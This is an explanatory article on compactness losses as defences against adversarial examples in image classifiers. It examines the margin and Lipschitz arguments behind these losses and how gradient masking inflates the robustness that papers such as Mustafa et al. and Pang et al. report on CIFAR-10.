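# Compact embeddings as a defence against adversarial examples, and the collapse of features they risk

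## Classifiers, embeddings and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has changed slightly so that a neural network puts it in the wrong class. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. One family of defences adds terms to the training loss that pull the network's internal representations of each class into a tight cluster, in the hope that a small change to an image will leave its representation inside the right cluster. However, the easiest way to bring points close together is to bring all of them together, whatever their class, and a network that represents cats and trucks by the same point cannot tell them apart. The designer of such a defence therefore has to keep the classes apart while tightening each cluster, and also has to show that tight clusters stop an attacker.

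### Encoder and head

The classifiers in question have two parts. The encoder, written f, is nearly the whole network: it takes an image x and computes a vector z = f(x), the embedding (many papers say "feature"). The head is the last layer. It holds one weight vector w_k for each of the K classes and turns the embedding into K scores, the logits:

s_k = w_k · z + b_k

The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. *An Orthogonal Classifier for Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Xu, Li and Yang, 2021), for example, uses a network with embeddings of 64 numbers for ten classes. The paper omits the constants b_k, which have little effect on the prediction, and the formulas below do the same.

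For training, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss penalises a low probability for the true class y:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

cross-entropy = −log p_y = −s_y + log Σ_j exp(s_j)

Lowering this loss means raising the true class's logit relative to the others. The loss has no term for the distance between embeddings, so two pictures of cats can both have a tiny loss while their embeddings lie far apart. A compactness regulariser is meant to address this by adding a loss term that pulls embeddings toward a centre, a pivot or one another.

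Classes i and j have equal scores when w_i · z = w_j · z. The embeddings that satisfy this equation form the decision boundary between the two classes, a flat surface through the origin at right angles to w_i − w_j. An attacker who wants a cat classified as a dog has to move z across this boundary but can change only x.

Many compactness losses treat w_k as the centre of class k and pull embeddings toward it. That makes sense only if being near w_k and scoring highest for class k are the same thing, and in general they are not. Take w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (3, 3). An embedding at (1, 0) sits exactly on w_1, yet its logits are 1 for class 1 and 3 for class 2, so class 2 wins simply because its weight vector is longer. Now expand the squared distance:

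‖z − w_k‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 w_k · z + ‖w_k‖²

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class. If all the weight vectors have equal length, ‖w_k‖² is also the same for every class, and only −2 w_k · z differs. The class with the smallest distance then has the largest logit. Xu and colleagues impose equal lengths for this reason, and also because a long weight vector can produce the largest logit for embeddings that point well away from it, which puts those embeddings close to a boundary.

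### Attacks and budgets

Suppose the network classifies an image x correctly as y. An adversarial example for x is a valid image x' that the network puts in some other class and that lies within a distance ε, the perturbation budget, of x. The changes that ε permits depend on the norm used to measure distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than ε. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows changes of up to eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Under the ℓ2 norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large change to a few pixels can use as much of the budget as a small change to many. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

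Real attackers have no reason to respect such limits. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but argue that the setting is defined well enough for careful work. They add that a network that fails under these small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

Most of the numbers in this field come from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Guessing at random gives 10% accuracy. A good network with ordinary training gets about 95%, and the best get over 99%. The usual limit on adversarial perturbations is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

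In a white-box attack the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, that is, how the loss responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and look at the outputs. The standard white-box attacks all search for a change that raises some loss:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step: x' = x + ε · sign(∇_x L). Every pixel value moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss L.
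- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, usually from a random starting point, and after each step moves the image back inside the budget if it has strayed out.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for the smallest change that makes a chosen wrong class win, by minimising the size of the change plus a penalty on the difference between logits. Evaluators now often run PGD on a version of that penalty, max_{j≠y} s_j − s_y, which is positive exactly when the network is wrong.

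Each of these has settings to choose, and a badly chosen step size makes a weak network look strong. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put together, removes the choice. It runs four attacks with the same settings for every network:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy, with a step size that halves when progress stalls.
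- APGD-DLR uses the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This divides a gap between logits by another gap between logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves it unchanged. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, again with nine targets.
- Square Attack is black-box: it tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and uses no gradients.

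An image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four of AutoAttack's attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic defended networks. For 48 of them, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but other attacks can succeed where it fails.

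### Adversarial training and what it costs

The defence that has held up best is to train on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem over the network's parameters θ:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ, within the budget, that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that keep the average loss low under these changes. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so each training step first runs PGD on the current batch of images and then updates the parameters on the perturbed images.

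Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 this way, with seven PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. It kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) found that a similar network with ordinary training fell to 0.00% under 20-step PGD.

One drawback of adversarial training is the time it takes. Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, about as much work as an ordinary parameter update, so training with K steps takes roughly K + 1 times as long as ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues measured 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that an iteration of the now common ten-step version takes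 nine times as much work as an ordinary one, a little below the eleven times this rule predicts.

Defences that change only the loss or the head are promoted partly because they need less computation, as they can train on clean images alone. This advantage is smaller than a sevenfold difference suggests, because Shafahi and colleagues found that one backward pass can supply the gradients for both the parameters and the image. Their method repeats each batch several times in a row, updating the network and the perturbation together, and makes fewer passes through the data to compensate. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes and the network reached 46.82% accuracy under 20-step PGD, slightly above the 45.84% they measured for the slow method.

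Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The network of Mądry and colleagues gets 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) checked whether this is typical by comparing 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary models of matched architecture. At 8/255, the robust models average 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. Their clean accuracy is on average 7.59 points below that of the ordinary models. More than half of the matches are to a related architecture rather than the same one, but the gap is similar, 7.92 points, for exact matches alone. The most robust model in the set has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy.

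A robust accuracy of 100% is probably unattainable at this budget, even for people. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had perturbed to fool their best network, and estimated that human accuracy on AutoAttack images levels off near 90%. In roughly a tenth of cases, the perturbed image no longer looks like its original label. The study was small, so the figure is rough.

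### Gradient masking

Gradient-based attacks all need a gradient that indicates which changes to the input will mislead the network. A defence can make the gradient useless for this without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. The attack then fails, although the network is as vulnerable as before. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part.

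Masking can happen by accident, and the cross-entropy makes it easy. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

∇_x CE = (p_y − 1) ∇_x s_y + Σ_{j≠y} p_j ∇_x s_j

When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1, every other p_j is close to 0, and the expression is close to zero. Computer arithmetic then rounds it to exactly zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Such confidence is weak evidence of robustness, because multiplying all the logits by 1,000 produces it without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein found that PGD on the cross-entropy was ineffective against a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, but became much more effective once they divided the network's logits by a constant.

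Compactness defences are exposed to this because many of them change the scale of the logits. Suppose the weight vectors are orthogonal and each has length 10, as in Xu and colleagues. An embedding that equals its class's weight vector has a logit of 100 for the right class and 0 for the other nine. Each wrong class then has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴, which is too small to give an attack on the cross-entropy a usable gradient.

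Three networks that Croce and Hein attacked illustrate the signs of masking. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent, at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
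| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues shows no obvious sign of misleading gradients. The three white-box attacks give results within half a point of each other, and the black-box Square Attack, which has less information, does worse than any of them. On the network by Atzmon and colleagues, attacks using two different losses give results almost 40 points apart, so testing with cross-entropy alone would have made it look nearly invulnerable. On the network by Xiao and colleagues, the black-box attack does better than every white-box attack. This should not happen if the gradients are useful to the attacker, since a white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows.

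Another warning sign is accuracy that keeps falling as the attack takes more steps. Some fall is normal at first. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network drops from 50.0% at seven PGD steps to 45.8% at 20, but then levels off, with Shafahi and colleagues measuring 45.29% at 100 steps. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack succeeds no more often. If it does, the search had not finished and the reported robustness is too high, whether or not masking is the cause. Athalye and colleagues list other signs, including one-step attacks that beat many-step attacks, and attacks that sometimes fail even when an unlimited budget lets them replace the whole image.

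A defence can show none of these signs and still depend on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, tested a defence that adds random noise inside the network and had passed every check on Athalye and colleagues' list. On images from 100 classes of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, at a budget of 4/255, the noise raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged its gradient over 25 samples of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the noise.

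An adaptive attack exposed that defence's weakness. The objective of such an attack is designed for the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues regard adaptive attacks as the most important part of any evaluation, because standard attacks were developed against older defences and may work badly on a new one. Against a compactness defence, an obvious candidate is an attack that ignores the cross-entropy and pushes the embedding straight toward another class's centre.

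## Why compact features should block small perturbations

A small change to the image can move the embedding only a limited distance, and the attack fails if the decision boundary is farther away than that. This argument for compact features is sound, but it depends on both distances. Compactness losses increase the distance to the boundary but have little effect on the encoder's sensitivity, which affects how far an attacker can move the embedding.

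### From feature margin to input radius

Suppose a classifier assigns each embedding to the class with the nearest centre. The centre of class k is μ_k, and D is the smallest distance between any two centres. The class radius r is the largest distance from any embedding to the centre of its own class.

Let z be an embedding of class y. The boundary between y and another class lies halfway between their centres, so it is at least D/2 from μ_y. Since z is at most r from μ_y, the triangle inequality gives

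feature margin ≥ D/2 − r

This is positive only if r is less than D/2, that is, if balls of radius r around the centres do not touch.

The Lipschitz constant L of the encoder is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs:

‖f(x') − f(x)‖ ≤ L ‖x' − x‖

A change to the image that is shorter than (D/2 − r)/L therefore moves the embedding by less than D/2 − r, which is too little to cross a boundary. So the prediction is safe within

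guaranteed input radius = (D/2 − r)/L

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove this step for any head in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, though they call the theorem "somewhat trivial". If the head's prediction stays the same within a distance m of the embedding, and the encoder stretches distances from the image by at most a factor of L, then the prediction stays the same within m/L of the image. For a nearest-centre head, they take m to be half the difference between the distance to the nearest wrong centre and the distance to the right one. The wrong centre is at least D − r away and the right one at most r, so m is at least D/2 − r.

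Researchers have linked the Lipschitz constant L to adversarial examples from the start. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) explained the instability of deep networks by how much each layer can stretch its input, and proposed penalising this stretching. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) combined L with the gap between logits to compute a lower bound on the size of any successful perturbation.

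Computing L exactly is NP-hard, even for a network with two layers. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) says it is usually far too high. If the centres are images and the classifier compares raw pixels, there is no encoder and L is 1. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) gives algorithms that compute the smallest successful perturbation exactly for nearest-prototype classifiers. But people use an encoder because Euclidean distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to what a picture shows.

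### A worked example

For CIFAR-10, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, use ten centres of length 10 in a simplex arrangement, meaning that the angles between them are all equal and as large as possible. For K centres the cosine of this angle is −1/(K − 1), here −1/9, so the distance between any two centres is

D = √(10² + 10² + 2 · 10 · 10 / 9) = √222.2 ≈ 14.9

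The usual budget of 8/255 is an ℓ∞ limit, while L here compares Euclidean distances. If all 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values of an image change by 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, the Euclidean length of the change is (8/255) · √3072, or about 1.74. A guarantee that covers every permitted change therefore requires (D/2 − r)/L > 1.74. The table shows the L needed for several class radii.

| Class radius r | Feature margin, at least | L must be below |
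|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.45 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 6.45 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.95 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 7.45 | 4.3 |

Compressing the classes matters more when they are loose. Reducing r from 7 to 6 more than triples the margin, from 0.45 to 1.45. Once the clusters are fairly tight, further compression gains little. Even moving from r = 1 to r = 0, the limit at which every clean image sits exactly on its class centre, raises the permissible L only from about 3.7 to 4.3. Halving L would double the guaranteed radius at any r.

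The condition for this guarantee is sufficient but not necessary. An encoder with L = 10 may still resist every attack at this budget, because the directions it stretches most may not lead to a boundary, or may require changing some pixel by more than the budget allows. The guarantee also requires r to cover the image under attack. A loss that makes r tiny on the training images does not ensure that a new image will land as close to its centre.

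Ordinary training can leave a network extremely sensitive to small changes in its input. Brau and colleagues plotted the gap between the true class's logit and the next largest around one CIFAR-10 image. For an ordinary 56-layer convolutional network (ResNet-56), the gap was 10.2 at the image itself and had vanished at a Euclidean distance of about 0.07, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by a third of a brightness step. They also plotted it for a network whose logits are constrained to have a Lipschitz constant L of at most 1, which guarantees that its prediction cannot change within a distance of about 0.24. The guaranteed radius is the gap divided by (√2 · L), so 0.24 corresponds to a gap of only 0.34. The second network's prediction was therefore safe more than three times as far from the image, even though its gap was about thirty times smaller.

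### Scale

Now multiply every embedding and every centre by the same positive number a. All distances in embedding space grow by this factor, so r becomes ar, D becomes aD and L becomes aL:

(aD/2 − ar)/(aL) = (D/2 − r)/L

Scaling the features and centres by the same factor does not change the guaranteed radius. The actual robustness also stays the same, because each image, clean or attacked, keeps the same nearest centre. Dividing everything in the example by ten gives centres of length 1, a class radius of 0.1 instead of 1, and a required L of 0.37 instead of 3.7. The clusters look ten times tighter, but the same attacks succeed. A small r is therefore not evidence of robustness unless D is known, and even the ratio r/D does not determine L.

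If the centres have equal lengths, r can change without affecting robustness even when the centres stay fixed. The nearest centre is then the one with the largest w_k · z, so halving every embedding z leaves the ranking and the predictions unchanged. But an embedding that sat exactly on its centre at length 10 is now 5 away from it.

One way to remove this ambiguity is to fix the scale of L, as Brau and colleagues do with networks in which no layer can stretch a distance, so L is at most 1 for the whole network. The feature margin is then a radius in image space, and in the example, D/2 − r would need to exceed 1.74. Making L smaller still would not help by itself, because the distances between embeddings shrink along with it, as Khan and colleagues point out. An encoder with L = 0 sends every image to the same point, so its output is perfectly stable but useless for telling images apart.

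### What compression does to L

Tight clusters restrict the encoder's sensitivity slightly as a side effect. In a cluster of radius r, two training images of the same class that are a distance d apart have embeddings at most 2r apart, so the encoder stretches the distance between them by a factor of at most 2r/d. But this bound applies only to the two images themselves. Close to either of them, the embedding can leave the cluster and come back, and an attacker searches for nearby inputs whose embeddings lie outside it.

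Between classes, compression makes L larger. Suppose the two closest images from different classes are a distance c apart. Their embeddings are at least D − 2r apart, so L must be at least (D − 2r)/c. Putting this into the guarantee gives

(D/2 − r)/L ≤ c/2

and r has dropped out. Tightening the clusters raises the feature margin, but it raises the smallest possible L by the same factor. The limit of c/2 is what one would expect, since an image halfway between the two cannot belong to both classes.

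Training could in principle reach this limit. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) shows that, for two classes, some function with L = 2/c classifies every training point correctly under any change shorter than c/2. The paper also argues that the training methods of the time fell far short of this limit. They underfitted, with guarantees about as weak on training data as on new data, and larger networks and longer training barely improved them.

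Khan and colleagues tried a loss that acts on L directly. They add random noise to each training image and penalise the encoder if the embedding moves more than 0.032 times as far as the image did. They then freeze the encoder and fit a nearest-prototype head with one prototype per class. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, this network kept about 53% accuracy under 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.20. Every network without the penalty had near-zero accuracy.

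The results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. The penalty helped against PGD but not against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which needed an average Euclidean change of 0.194 to fool the prototype classifier with or without the penalty. The encoder also exceeded its limit on 95% of the noisy copies, and on average the noise moved embeddings 0.081 times as far as it moved the images. These figures understate how far an attacker could move the embeddings, because the noise was in random directions and L depends on the worst one.

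### Non-overlapping polytopes

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, come closest to stating the inequality as the reason for a compactness loss. They start from the set of all embeddings that an attacker can reach from an image x:

P_ε(x) = { f(x + δ) : ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε }

They call this set the adversarial polytope, although it need not be convex. Their Proposition 1 is that attackers succeed less often when the polytopes of images from different classes overlap less. Proposition 2 uses λ, the largest distance from the centre of a polytope to the edge of a convex shape that encloses it. If the two closest samples from different classes are more than 2λ apart, a decision boundary exists that no perturbation within the budget can cross.

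Proposition 2 is the margin-Lipschitz inequality in different notation. The closest samples from different classes are at least D − 2r apart, so the condition holds whenever D/2 − r > λ. If the budget ε is a Euclidean length and the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation within the budget can move an embedding by at most Lε. If we take f(x) as the centre of the polytope, λ is at most Lε, so the condition holds whenever D/2 − r > Lε.

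Both propositions therefore concern perturbed inputs. Mustafa and colleagues train with the prototype conformity loss, which pulls the embeddings of training images toward learned class centres and pushes them away from the centres of other classes. This loss acts on r and D but does not include x + δ, and they assume a value of λ without bounding it. If the encoder separates the classes by stretching all distances, λ grows along with the margin and the condition is no closer to being met.

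Mustafa and colleagues' own results show that the condition did not hold. On CIFAR-10, the network trained this way without adversarial examples classified 90.45% of clean images correctly, but only 27.2% under ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.03. If the condition had held and the head's boundary had been in the right place, the attack would have changed no predictions. They also trained versions on attacked images, where the loss does act on some perturbed inputs, but only because adversarial training supplies them.

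### Sample density

Pang and colleagues argue from the number of training images near an embedding. They define the sample density at z as the number of training embeddings in a small region around it, ΔN, divided by the region's volume:

SD(z) = ΔN / Vol(ΔB)

As the region they take a thin shell of embeddings that all have nearly the same loss C.

Theorem 1 of Pang and colleagues covers a family of softmax losses whose logits are squared distances to class centres, with a different scale for each class. The density of embeddings for a training image then depends on how many training images share both its class and its strongest wrong class. They put that number at N/K² on average for N training images and K classes, which is 500 for CIFAR-10. In one of the two cases they distinguish, the density also falls toward zero as the loss does, because moving embeddings farther out can always lower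 the loss. The theorem does not cover ordinary cross-entropy, which corresponds to equal scales. For that case they observe only that the loss places embeddings between two parallel planes and does not control their density.

Theorem 2 covers the loss they propose instead, the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, which is half the squared distance from an embedding to a class centre fixed before training. Embeddings with loss C lie on a sphere of radius √(2C) around the centre. In d dimensions their result is

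SD(z) ∝ N_k · p_k(C) / C^((d−1)/2)

where N_k is the number of training images in the class (5,000 for CIFAR-10) and p_k(C) describes how common the loss value C is among them. As C shrinks, the density rises steeply. (The proof treats the change in C as if it were the thickness of the shell. With the true thickness the exponent is (d − 2)/2, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

Both theorems count only training images, and neither covers perturbed images or how fast the embedding moves when the image changes. To get from density to robustness, Pang and colleagues rely on 2018 work by Schmidt and colleagues, who showed that learning a robust classifier can take far more samples than learning an ordinary one, and conjectured that common datasets are too small. Pang and colleagues reason that a dense region of embedding space contains enough samples locally. This step is weak because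 packing the embeddings of 5,000 cat images more tightly adds no new images and gives no information about where the encoder sends the images in between.

Measuring compression by density also greatly exaggerates its benefit. With embeddings of 64 numbers, halving the class radius from 1 to 0.5 divides the volume of the ball around the centre by 2⁶⁴, so the average density rises by a factor of about 18 billion billion. But in the worked example, this raises the feature margin only from 6.45 to 6.95.

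### No room for attacks

In *Robust Representation via Dynamic Feature Aggregation*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2022) aim to compress the whole embedding space. They argue that an ordinary network leaves large empty regions between classes, where adversarial examples land, and that making data from different classes dense around the decision boundary leaves no space for attacks.

This conflicts with the margin argument, because embeddings that crowd around a boundary have a feature margin close to zero. An attacker also does not need empty space, because an attack on a picture of a cat succeeds wherever the head classifies the embedding as "dog". That includes the middle of a dense cluster of real dogs, and any classifier that can recognise dogs has such a region. Training cannot close off the space between clusters either. The encoder is continuous, so if an image fades gradually from a cat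 into a dog, its embedding must cross a boundary somewhere on the way. Robustness depends on how much the image has to change before that happens, which again depends on L as well as on the margin.

The loss that Liu and colleagues use blends two training images and pulls their embeddings toward the embedding of the mixture. It therefore constrains the encoder beyond the training points, along the straight line between the two images. But a typical mixture is far outside the perturbation budget of either image, and an attacker can also perturb an image in directions off that line. Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem that minimising this loss makes the encoder Lipschitz. If the theorem established a small enough Lipschitz constant L, it would limit how far a small perturbation can move an embedding, which is the premise missing from their picture of a crowded embedding space.

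## Losses that pull features toward learned class centres

The most direct way to shrink the class radius r is to give each class a centre and penalise each embedding for its distance from its class's centre. *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced such a penalty, the centre loss, for a task without attackers. Later defences also pull embeddings toward their class centres, and they add a repulsion that pushes different classes apart.

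### Centre loss

A face recogniser has to compare people who were not in its training set. The head only has scores for the people it was trained on, so the system compares the embeddings of two photographs directly. Training with cross-entropy alone does not make the embeddings well suited to this comparison. When Wen and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with two-dimensional embeddings, so that they could plot them, the ten digits formed separate but widely spread clusters.

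Their remedy is to add up squared distances over a mini-batch, the small group of training images that the network processes in one step:

L_C = ½ Σ_i ‖z_i − μ_{y_i}‖²

Here μ_{y_i} is the centre of image i's class. The gradient with respect to the embedding z_i is z_i − μ_{y_i}, so the pull on the embedding is proportional to its distance from the centre.

Ideally μ_k would be the mean of all the embeddings in class k. But the encoder changes at every step, and recomputing the mean would take a pass through the whole training set each time. Wen and colleagues move the centres a little after each mini-batch instead. If the batch contains n images of class k, with mean embedding m_k, their update is

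μ_k ← μ_k + α · n/(n + 1) · (m_k − μ_k)

The rate α, between 0 and 1, limits the damage that a few mislabelled images can do. With α = 0.5, a single image moves its centre a quarter of the way toward itself. A class with no images in the batch keeps its old centre. In the face training, a batch of 256 images could include at most 256 of the 17,189 people in the training set, so over 98% of the centres stayed fixed in any one step while the encoder changed. On CIFAR-10, a batch of that size has about 25 images per class, so outdated centres are hardly a problem.

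The full loss is the cross-entropy plus λ · L_C, with λ = 0.003 in the main experiments. The encoder receives gradients from both terms. The head's weight vectors w_k receive gradients only from the cross-entropy, and the centres change only through the update rule above. The loss therefore does not force μ_k and w_k to align, and an embedding can be close to μ_k without the logit for class k exceeding the others by a large margin.

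Centre loss compresses each class but has no term for the distance between classes. Only the cross-entropy loss keeps classes apart, and without it the embeddings and centres would all shrink to zero. In face recognition, adding centre loss to cross-entropy raised accuracy at judging whether two photographs show the same person from 97.37% to 99.28% on a standard test set. It also raised the success rate at finding a person among a million strangers from 41.9% to 65.2%.

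### The prototype conformity loss

Mustafa and colleagues, who argued from non-overlapping polytopes, took centre loss as their starting point and added explicit repulsion. For one image of class y, Mustafa and colleagues define the prototype conformity loss as

L_PC = ‖z − μ_y‖ − 1/(K − 1) · Σ_{j≠y} ( ‖z − μ_j‖ + ‖μ_y − μ_j‖ )

The first term pulls the embedding z toward its own class centre. The second pushes z away from the other K − 1 centres, based on its average distance to them. The third does not contain z and only pushes the centres away from one another. The network learns the centres along with its weights.

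It is not obvious that a loss with this much repulsion still compresses anything. It does, because by the triangle inequality

‖z − μ_j‖ ≤ ‖z − μ_y‖ + ‖μ_y − μ_j‖

Moving z away from its own centre therefore never lowers the repulsion term by more than it raises the attraction term, so for given centres no position gives a lower loss than μ_y. Moving the centres farther apart, however, always lowers the loss.

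This depends on the distances not being squared. In the journal version, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, square all three. Then ‖z‖² appears once with a plus sign and, on average, once with a minus sign, and the gradient becomes

∂L_PC/∂z = 2 · ( average of the other centres − μ_y )

The gradient of the squared loss doesn't depend on the embedding, so it pushes all images of a class equally hard in the same direction, and two embeddings of one class stay exactly as far apart as they were. The loss separates classes but doesn't directly compress them. Both papers report the same CIFAR-10 results for the loss, so at most one of the two formulas can have produced them.

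Mustafa and colleagues apply the loss at three depths of ResNet-110, a convolutional network with 110 layers, which they divide into five parts before the head. After the third and fourth parts, an auxiliary branch averages each feature map over the image to produce a shorter vector for the loss. The first branch also has a small extra layer. The fifth part supplies the final embedding. Each depth has its own set of centres, and the total loss is the cross-entropy at the head plus the three prototype conformity losses. They found that choosing the nearest centre works as well as the ordinary head, so they use the head for predictions.

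Training has two stages. On CIFAR-10, the network trains for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) on cross-entropy alone, then for 300 epochs on the joint loss. Mustafa and colleagues explain on their code page that the first stage makes clusters form faster. This makes sense, since pulling features toward class centres helps little while the classes are still mixed together.

The method takes about seven times as long to train as an ordinary network. Mustafa and colleagues report that an epoch takes 102.9 seconds with the joint loss and 25.9 seconds with cross-entropy. Their 300 joint epochs therefore take about 8.6 hours, compared with 1.2 hours for the 164 epochs of their ordinary network. Shafahi and colleagues measured the same factor for seven-step adversarial training.

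### What Mustafa and colleagues measured

The network that kept 27.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD had the loss at three depths. An ordinarily trained ResNet-110 kept 0.01%. Mustafa and colleagues also tried the loss at other depths, with the same budget of 0.03:

| Loss applied after part | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90.80 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 74.30 | 0.01 |
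| 2 | 81.92 | 8.04 |
| 3 | 88.75 | 10.47 |
| 4 | 90.51 | 11.90 |
| 5 | 91.11 | 13.56 |
| 4 and 5 | 90.63 | 20.70 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 90.45 | 27.23 |

Applying the loss to the last embedding helps more than applying it to any other single embedding, but adding it to the two earlier ones as well doubles the gain. The margin argument does not predict this extra gain. The head takes only the last embedding as input, so compressing an earlier one can improve robustness only if it increases the margin at the last embedding or makes the encoder less sensitive. Compressing it could also just make the network harder to search with PGD, and the ablation does not show which explanation is correct.

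Pushing different classes apart seems to matter. When Mustafa and colleagues swapped in other losses at the same depths, contrastive and triplet loss, which directly push apart images of different classes, reached 24.5% and 25.5%, while centre loss reached 6.9%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, contrastive and triplet loss reached only about 9%, against 25.9% for the prototype conformity loss.

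Adding adversarial training raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 46.7%. The network trained on clean and PGD-perturbed images together, with perturbation budgets drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.05. Its clean accuracy also rose, from 90.45% to 91.89%, although adversarial training normally lowers it by several points. The perturbed training images may not have been very hard. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) also combines adversarial training with attraction to the right prototype and repulsion from the wrong ones.

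Mustafa and colleagues were aware of gradient masking and gave three reasons for thinking that their network was free of it:

- Iterative attacks beat one-step attacks. Without adversarial training, FGSM left accuracy at 67.7%, far higher than PGD did.
- White-box attacks beat black-box ones. PGD images made for a different network, a VGG-19, left accuracy at 76.4%.
- Accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows.

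They also ran an adaptive attack, in which PGD maximises the joint loss and so uses the learned centres. Accuracy fell from 27.2% to 27.09%, and from 46.7% to 44.75% for the network trained on PGD images.

These checks are weaker than they look. Images made for a VGG-19 test only whether attacks transfer between two networks, and an attacker who can query the defended network has much more information. The adaptive attack still includes cross-entropy in its objective, whose gradient vanishes when the network is confident, and it still stops after ten steps. The 2019 paper sets each step at a tenth of the budget, so PGD from a random starting point often cannot reach the far edge of the permitted range. The 2020 paper gives the step size as a quarter of the budget, with identical results. Nobody doubled the number of steps to see whether accuracy would keep falling. Croce and Hein later measured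 0.28% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network trained with this loss.

### Confining features to a sphere

An earlier defence uses no centres at all. For Ranjan, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Network Robustness against Adversarial Attacks with Compact Convolution*, "compact" has its mathematical meaning of closed and bounded. They rescale every embedding to a fixed length α before the head reads it:

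z → α · z/‖z‖

All embeddings then lie on a sphere. Cross-entropy is still the only loss, and it alone keeps the classes apart, but training can no longer lower it by making embeddings longer. Training has to turn each embedding toward the weight vector of its class, which also narrows the spread of directions within a class.

A perturbed embedding cannot move far on a bounded surface, as Ranjan and colleagues argue, but the decision boundaries run across the same surface. If the head has no constants b_k, rescaling an embedding does not change the ranking of its logits, so adding this step to a trained network would not change any predictions. Any gain must therefore come from the effect of rescaling on training.

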